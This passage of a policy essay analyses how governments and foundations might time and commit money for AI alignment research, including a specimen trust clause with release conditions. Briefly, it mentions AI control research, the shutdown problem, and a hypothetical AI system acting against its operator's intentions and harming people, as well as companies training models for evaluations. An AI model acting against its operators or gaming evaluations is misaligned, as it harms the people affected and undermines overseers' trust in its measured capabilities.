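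Foundations have already done some of this in other sciences. When the US government cut research funding, some philanthropies extended their grants to postdocs and graduate students, as Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* reported. They could help only selectively, because a 20 per cent cut in federal support for university and non-profit research would come to $12.7 billion, nearly half of what philanthropy spends on that research. Foundations could cover a gap in alignment funding much more easily. About £15 million would pay 200 publicly funded researchers for six months at £150,000 a year each, and Coefficient Giving committed many times that in August.

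Nobody has promised to keep such a reserve, and Coefficient Giving is committing its money quickly, so a ministry can't rely on being rescued. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* lists doubts about the large funders' capital or future giving among the reasons for others to spend more slowly. A ministry should ask for a written commitment with a sum and a trigger, such as a delay of more than 60 days in a public payment.

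The remaining option is for both governments and foundations to spend early because more private money is coming. If it comes, governments that spend later will compete with private funders for the same projects. Suppose again that research rises with the square root of spending. If private funders spend four times as much in 2029 as they do now, an additional pound will buy only half as much research. With an even chance of that happening, the pound loses a quarter of its expected value, and the department's break-even multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.7.

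That is a strong reason for a ministry not to hold money for ordinary project grants. But the new money may never come, or may go to other causes. Organisations that had doubled in size to prepare for it would then have to dismiss people, much as American laboratories struggled after the NIH doubling. A ministry can limit this risk by setting aside the full three-year cost of the posts it creates, so that they are funded even if Anthropic's share price falls.

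On present evidence, a government should spend early on people and training, commit the money for several years, and leave most of the emergency reserve to foundations. It would need a good reason to keep a large reserve of its own, such as a credible sign that private funders were about to leave the field.

### Resolution and the British institute

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the publicly funded AI Security Institute, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. He called the Institute his favourite job to date and said he would continue to advise it. Neither the Institute nor private funders seem to have planned this link between public and private work.

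The new organisation launched as Sequent and later became Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the Institute's alignment team were among its founders, and more of the team were due to follow. They joined forces with Timaeus, a non-profit that studies alignment using a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley and remote staff in cities including London and Melbourne.

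Its founders want more confidence that a system is aligned before anyone trains it, and plan to combine theory, experiments and a great deal of automated research. They think AI companies have concentrated on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They want to be free to warn others if their research shows that alignment is harder than companies hope. One large organisation can share the cost of the security that companies may demand before giving access to their most advanced models, and can raise money more easily than several small ones.

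Six weeks after their first conversation about it, Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other groups. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the grant is worth about £119 million, almost exactly the extra sum Britain promised the whole Institute in October.

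The record doesn't show that foundation money alone drew the alignment team out of government. Irving gave a family reason for leaving, and the other researchers' reasons are not public. The Institute's leadership was changing anyway. It gained a new director and a chief strategy officer in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In September its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, announced a move to a smaller role as vice-chair because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

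The team that ran the Alignment Project lost its most senior people in the year when the Institute had promised a second round. The project's website gives no reason for the change of plan, but the departures are a plausible explanation, because the programme needs staff to read proposals and help applicants. If so, the programme stopped for lack of staff when the Institute's budget was about to grow.

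The move could well be an improvement for the field as a whole, because the same researchers will work on the same problem with far more computing power and fewer other duties. But the government loses ready access to their advice. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that in his first few days officials asked him to help with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. An adviser in Berkeley can do some of that work, but not at short notice every week. A ministry also needs its own experts to judge grant applications, including any from Resolution.

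Pay makes these experts hard to keep. In a job advertisement headed *Sub Team Lead*, the Institute offered £105,000 to £145,000 for a researcher to lead its team on AI control, which studies how to limit the damage a misaligned system can do. Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. Raising the pay of ten senior staff by £100,000 each would cost the Institute £1 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of its extra money for each year if it spreads that money evenly over three years. Civil service rules may not allow such a raise, and it would add nobody to the field if it only drew people back from Resolution.

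Recruiting from outside the field would be better. Resolution's founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and they don't currently intend to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. A government could fill this gap by funding university posts for early-career researchers and paying Resolution's senior staff to supervise them for a few hours a week. It should also check that each of the Alignment Project's 60 grantees still has an expert adviser, since the programme offered this support.

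### Company money in public programmes

The Alignment Project already combines public and private money. OpenAI's contribution makes up 21 per cent of the fund, enough for about 12 average-sized grants. The project also lists Amazon Web Services and several venture investors among its backers. Transformer reported that Amazon and Anthropic supplied computing at the launch.

OpenAI says that its donation does not influence how the programme chooses projects. This is easy to believe for the first round, because the money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. On the seven-person advisory board, Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Neither connection is evidence of bias, and a board without anyone who knew the companies' systems would give worse advice.

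The greater risk is in later rounds, when an official who hopes for another £5.6 million from OpenAI may hesitate to fund a project designed to show that OpenAI's safety methods fail, even without pressure from the company. OpenAI itself argues that independent teams should test ideas that don't fit any company's plans, so these projects are the ones to watch for signs of such hesitation.

Company contributions to other public programmes are growing. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply Britain's new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits and model access, twice what the government is spending on it, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits probably cost a company much less than their face value. They can also be spent only on that company's models, so a laboratory that builds its methods around those models will find it awkward to switch.

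Some non-profits try to protect themselves by having several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents varied supporters as a way to keep research independent, although one of them is a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Several funders are safer than one if they are independent of each other. But if most of the new philanthropy comes from people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, a non-profit could have five donors whose wealth depends on the same two companies. Tax revenue depends much less on those companies, which is a good reason for governments to keep funding alignment even while private donors can outspend them.

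A ministry that accepts company money can take precautions, such as requiring the company to pay before the call for proposals opens, keeping company staff out of funding decisions, and publishing each contributor's share of the fund. It should also set aside some purely public money for research that tests the contributors' models, with enough computing for that research to continue if a company withdraws its computing credits.

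## Writing the conditions for releasing later money

A ministry that wants to spend some of its alignment money later can sign a binding agreement now that states the conditions for releasing it, instead of leaving it in a reserve that the next finance minister can take. If the agreement raised the chance of the money still being available in three years from 70 to 95 per cent, the break-even multiplier for an ordinary department would fall from 2.8 to about 2.0. But the ministry has to decide today what would be a good reason to spend in 2029, and funders have often chosen such conditions badly.

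### Ways to commit now and pay later

| Instrument | When the funder pays | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tranches | In stages, as the recipient reaches milestones | Both: the funder may lose the early stages, and the recipient may hire people for a stage that never comes |
| Prize | After someone solves a stated problem | The contestants, who pay for their own work |
| Advance purchase commitment | When a supplier delivers something that meets a specification | The supplier, until its product qualifies |
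| Computing contract | A fee to keep capacity available, then the rest on use | The funder, who loses the fee if it never needs the capacity |
| Standing expert panel | Within days of an application | The funder |

Tranches suit alignment fairly well because they pay salaries from the start. The largest example is the $52 million of Resolution's grant that depends on hiring and computing needs, but it is too recent to judge. Milestones protect a funder only if it is willing to stop paying, as the US health department did with Project BioShield's anthrax vaccine contract. A milestone such as "publish a method for detecting deception" will reliably produce a publication, but the method may not work. It is safer to tie the money to things a funder can count, such as filled posts, and let experts judge the research separately.

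Prizes are cheap for the funder, but they exclude anyone who can't afford to work unpaid. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 over a year and a half to a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. That contest was too small to show much about how well prizes work. A contest for ideas would also be harder to run now, because AI agents can write plausible entries for a few dollars each and somebody has to read them. A computer can check entries for a mathematical proof prize, though people still have to choose a theorem that matters for safety.

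The evidence on advance purchase commitments is much better. Six donors put up $1.5 billion to speed up the development, supply and use of vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia (Boston Consulting Group, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, 2016). They topped up the price of early doses, and in return manufacturers promised to sell later doses to poor countries at a capped price. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance behind the scheme, added $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2020, and the supply contracts run until 2029.

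The final evaluation, which Gavi has summarised, drew on interviews with 71 experts and a comparison with three other vaccines. After serious shortages in the first few years, supply grew quickly. The scheme probably saved lives by getting the vaccine to children who would otherwise have missed it. But a new competitor arrived too late to bring prices down much, and the evaluators found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) called for a close review of the model's problems because COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, had borrowed heavily from the model.

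The commitment had the least effect on new research, which is what an alignment funder mainly wants. It worked best at expanding the supply of something the donors could specify, and nobody can yet write a specification for an aligned model. RESI, an institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, points out that testing can find failures but can't show that important classes of problems are absent. A ministry could still use the method to buy services it can describe exactly. For example, a promise to buy 20 independent safety audits a year for four years would give a new testing group a reason to hire.

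### Arranging computing and reviewers in advance

When Covid-19 arrived, American agencies, companies and universities took about a week to work out how to lend computing time to researchers studying the virus. Their consortium eventually had 43 members, reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 of them, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). It could start quickly because it used the National Science Foundation's existing system for handling proposals. But it had no formal agreements on who would own the results, so it could support only research that people could publish openly. Other scientists' projects also had to wait while the consortium's projects used the machines.

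The National Science and Technology Council therefore proposed a permanent reserve with contracts signed beforehand. Its office would cost $2 million a year and its software another $2 million. Agencies would also buy about 20 per cent more computing than they normally need and use the extra capacity for ordinary work until an emergency. Progress has been slow. NITRD, which coordinates federal research on computing, still describes the reserve's office as a pilot and lists a report on a tabletop exercise from December 2024.

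Alignment researchers would face a problem that virologists didn't, because in an AI emergency the companies with the most chips would want them for their own work, and one of those companies might have caused the emergency. During the consultation on the reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that suppliers should not be able to opt out when somebody needs their machines. A ministry's contract should be at least that strict, and should state the number of chip-hours, the notice period and the penalty for refusing. At least one supplier should be a company that doesn't develop advanced AI. Gifts of credits are a poor substitute for such a contract. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own Tinker service, which could help a single project but not a whole programme at short notice.

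Reviewers can also be ready in advance. Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and economist Tyler Cowen launched Fast Grants in April 2020 because they worried that the National Institutes of Health was moving too slowly (Fortune, 2023). a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, the founders' own account, describes how it worked. Scientists could apply in under 30 minutes, and 4,000 did so in the first week. The fund decided its first grants within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. Over the year it raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, which works out at roughly $190,000 each.

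Twenty reviewers handled more than 6,000 applications. Each worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours, so an application got at most eight minutes of reviewer time on average. At least three reviewers looked at every project that won money, but they didn't all have to like it. In a later survey, 64 per cent of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 per cent said the grant had saved them a few months. Recipients have a reason to answer favourably, and the founders concede that most might eventually have found money elsewhere. Few of the drug trials the grants funded took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

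Alignment funders could copy the short form, the small staff and the tolerance for disagreement. Copying the eight-minute reviews would be riskier, because the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues hardly agreed on proposals until they had discussed them. An alignment panel should therefore discuss proposals in calm periods, rank them once a year, and use its power to pay quickly to fund the top-ranked ones.

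### What makes a good release condition

In 2017 the World Bank bought up to $425 million of insurance to help the world's poorest countries respond to pandemics. The insurance paid only after at least 12 weeks, and only if an outbreak met several conditions at once, covering cases, deaths, spread and growth. For Covid-19, the growth condition was first met on March 31, 2020, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). An outside firm confirmed this in mid-April, and the steering body allocated $195.84 million on April 27. The countries had received all of it by September 30, six months after the growth condition was first met. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

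Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, blames much of the delay and complexity on the growth condition. By the time the insurance paid, 59 of the countries it covered had reported cases. Meenan also thinks it might easily not have paid at all if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* argued against renewing the insurance, and the World Bank let it end that July.

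The same facility also had a smaller pot of cash, which its steering body could release at its discretion. That pot paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. The insurance paid nothing for Ebola in 2019, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end*. So it seems wise to give someone the power to release money when the written conditions miss an obvious emergency.

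Requiring many conditions at once is dangerous even if each is sensible. If seven independent conditions each have a 90 per cent chance of holding in a real emergency, the chance that all seven will hold is only 48 per cent. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion article, recommends simpler conditions that release money sooner and more often, even though this costs more. The argument is stronger for alignment, because money released after a false alarm still buys research. If a false alarm wastes a third of the money's value and a missed emergency wastes all of it, the funder should release the money whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 25 per cent.

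Four questions help to sort good conditions from bad ones:

- Can people outside the AI companies and the grantees see whether it holds?
- Could anyone who gains or loses from the release change the answer?
- Will it leave enough time? If the panel needs two weeks to decide, the funder a month to sign, the team four months to hire and the research a year, the condition has to hold about 18 months before the arrival date.
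- Which named body decides, and by when?

### Five possible conditions

| Condition | Visible to outsiders | Who could manipulate it | Leaves time for work | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Yes | Only those who can change the agreement | By luck | Backstop |
| A measured AI capability | Partly, since the best models may be secret | Companies, by withholding models or training for the test | Yes, if the threshold is low | Main condition |
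| An incident | Only if someone reports it | Companies by hiding it, officials by stretching the definition | Often not | Additional condition |
| A hiring target | Yes, from payrolls | Grantees, by poaching staff or renaming posts | Yes | Checking that the field can use more money |
| A research result | Mostly to specialists | Researchers, by solving an easier version | Unpredictable | Rarely on its own |

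A named panel can decide whether any of these conditions has been met, but a date leaves much less to argue about than a capability or a research result.

Capability is the most attractive condition because it tracks the danger directly, but it is hard to measure. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, two reasonable people could disagree by 15 months about when a model had crossed a threshold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most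 relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A condition based on the rate of change may be more reliable than one based on a fixed level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Economists have a similar rule for recessions. In *Direct stimulus payments to individuals*, Sahm proposed paying households automatically once the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. A fixed level can take much longer to trigger payments. In the recession that began in December 2007, American unemployment took ten months to reach the 6.5 per cent threshold for extended benefits.

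However, the time horizon is a less even scale than unemployment. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models are well past 30 minutes, but a new set of longer tasks could contain another easy stretch, and progress through it would look like a sudden acceleration.

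Anthropic's own threshold shows how a condition can stay in dispute when nobody has the final word on whether it has been met. The company promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, based on 11 weeks inside the company, estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which covers both sides of the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

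A company that must take expensive measures after crossing a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how people used the models. Grantees waiting for money have an incentive to conclude that the threshold has been crossed, so neither they nor the company should decide whether it has.

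A ministry can avoid some of this by running its own test, since it mainly needs to know whether AI can do alignment research yet. It could use the six-monthly check in which AI systems redo parts of finished projects, as long as it kept its sample private so that companies couldn't train for the tasks. The results would still leave out the companies' secret models.

Incidents are easier for the public to understand, but they come late, and governments often find new money after them anyway, as Britain did after the Hugging Face attack. Most of Britain's new money went to security, so an incident condition is still useful for getting some to alignment research quickly.

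Research results are the worst release condition for most purposes. Even in interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, researchers have no accepted standard for judging whether a result helps safety, according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). A ministry could reasonably release money when an independent team reproduces a specific finding on a newer model, but it shouldn't wait for researchers to "solve" a problem.

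### A specimen clause

This clause is for a British ministry with £30 million that it doesn't want to spend all at once. It assumes the Treasury lets the ministry pay the whole sum to an independent trust at the start. The figures are illustrative.

1. The Department pays £30 million to the Trust on 1 April 2027. The Trust may spend it only on alignment research and the preparations in paragraph 2.
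2. By 31 March 2029 the Trust spends £3 million on reviewers, a ranked list of proposals, contracts for computing time and one rehearsal a year.
3. The Trust releases £12 million as soon as one of these conditions holds:
   - (a) Two of three named evaluators report that AI systems can do half of the work in the Trust's private sample of alignment projects.
   - (b) The AI Security Institute, or a foreign body named in the schedule, confirms that an AI system acted against its operator's intentions and seriously harmed people or systems outside the company that built it.
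   - (c) The date is 1 April 2029.
4. The Trust releases the remaining £15 million when its grantees have filled three-quarters of the posts in their grants. Recruits from other alignment organisations do not count.
5. A panel of seven decides whether a condition holds. Any member or named evaluator may ask for a decision, which the panel publishes within 14 days. If it misses that deadline, the Trust treats the condition as satisfied. Members with a financial interest abstain, and the panel fills its own vacancies. Five members together may release money for an emergency that paragraph 3 does not cover.
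6. On 31 March 2031 this agreement expires. The Trust commits any remaining money to extending its best grants, then to the highest-ranked proposals on its list. None of it returns to the Department.

The ministry could start with the Alignment Project's advisory board, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Zico Kolter, as an OpenAI director, would have to abstain from any decision in which the company had a financial interest.

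**Fast AI progress.** Suppose two evaluators report in October 2027 that AI can do half of the sample. The panel agrees within two weeks, and the Trust can fund the top 26 proposals on its list at £450,000 each. But it can't spend the other £15 million until grantees fill three-quarters of their posts, which they can't do in a few weeks, especially while everybody else is hiring. Paragraph 4 of the clause needs another sentence saying that, after a release under 3(a), the panel may spend the £15 million on computing for existing teams without waiting for the hiring target. The contracts from paragraph 2 would let those teams start using the computing almost at once.

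If progress is slow and neither the capability condition nor the incident condition holds, the Trust releases the £12 million on 1 April 2029. Grantees hire over the following year, and the Trust probably releases the rest in 2030. If hiring goes badly, the default in paragraph 6 applies in 2031. If advanced AI then arrives in 2045, the Trust will have spent its money earlier than ideal, although some of the people it paid for will still be working. Until it releases the money, the Trust should at least invest it safely so that inflation doesn't erode it.

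**A change of government.** Britain has to hold a general election by August 2029, which is why the date in paragraph 3 is in April. If an earlier election brings in ministers who would rather fund cyber-defence, the department's budget will contain no alignment reserve for them to cut. To redirect the money, they would have to persuade the trustees or pass a law. They could still tell the Institute not to confirm any incidents, but they couldn't block the foreign body or the evaluators, or change the date. An American version would be weaker because the Trust would hold a signed grant, and the administration has cancelled or suspended many of those since 2025.

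### How these clauses fail

A condition can be met too late to be useful. The yearly rehearsal should reveal this if the Trust pretends that a condition has just been met and counts the days until the first researcher could start work. In a real case, the warning sign is that specialists already talk about the event in the past tense while the panel is still waiting for a report. Lowering the threshold or requiring fewer approvals would fix this. The Covid-19 insurance could have paid at least two weeks earlier if nobody had needed to wait for the growth calculation.

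A condition may also never be met, which is harder to notice because nothing happens. Each year the panel should list the past year's events that it would have liked to respond to and check whether the clause would have allowed it. If the clause would have blocked two responses in a row, that is a good reason to rewrite the condition. If most of the money remains six months before the expiry date, the Trust should start preparing for the default use so that it doesn't have to choose projects in the final week.

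When a condition is being gamed, the number in the clause usually stops matching what it is supposed to measure. For example, grantees fill their posts, but the number of people in the field stays the same. AI systems score much higher on the private sample but no higher on new tasks, which suggests the sample has leaked. Officials who want the money may start describing ordinary software faults as AI incidents. The Trust should replace a quarter of its sample every year and have someone outside the panel check a few decisions.

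The Trust may also release money on time but find that nobody can use it. The shortage of grantmakers could get worse, because dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If the Trust has committed less than half of a release after six months, it is probably short of reviewers or good proposals. If it has signed the grants but researchers haven't started, something else is delaying the work, as ethics boards delayed the drug trials. In alignment research, an AI company might take three months to approve access to its models, so the Trust should agree the terms of access in advance.
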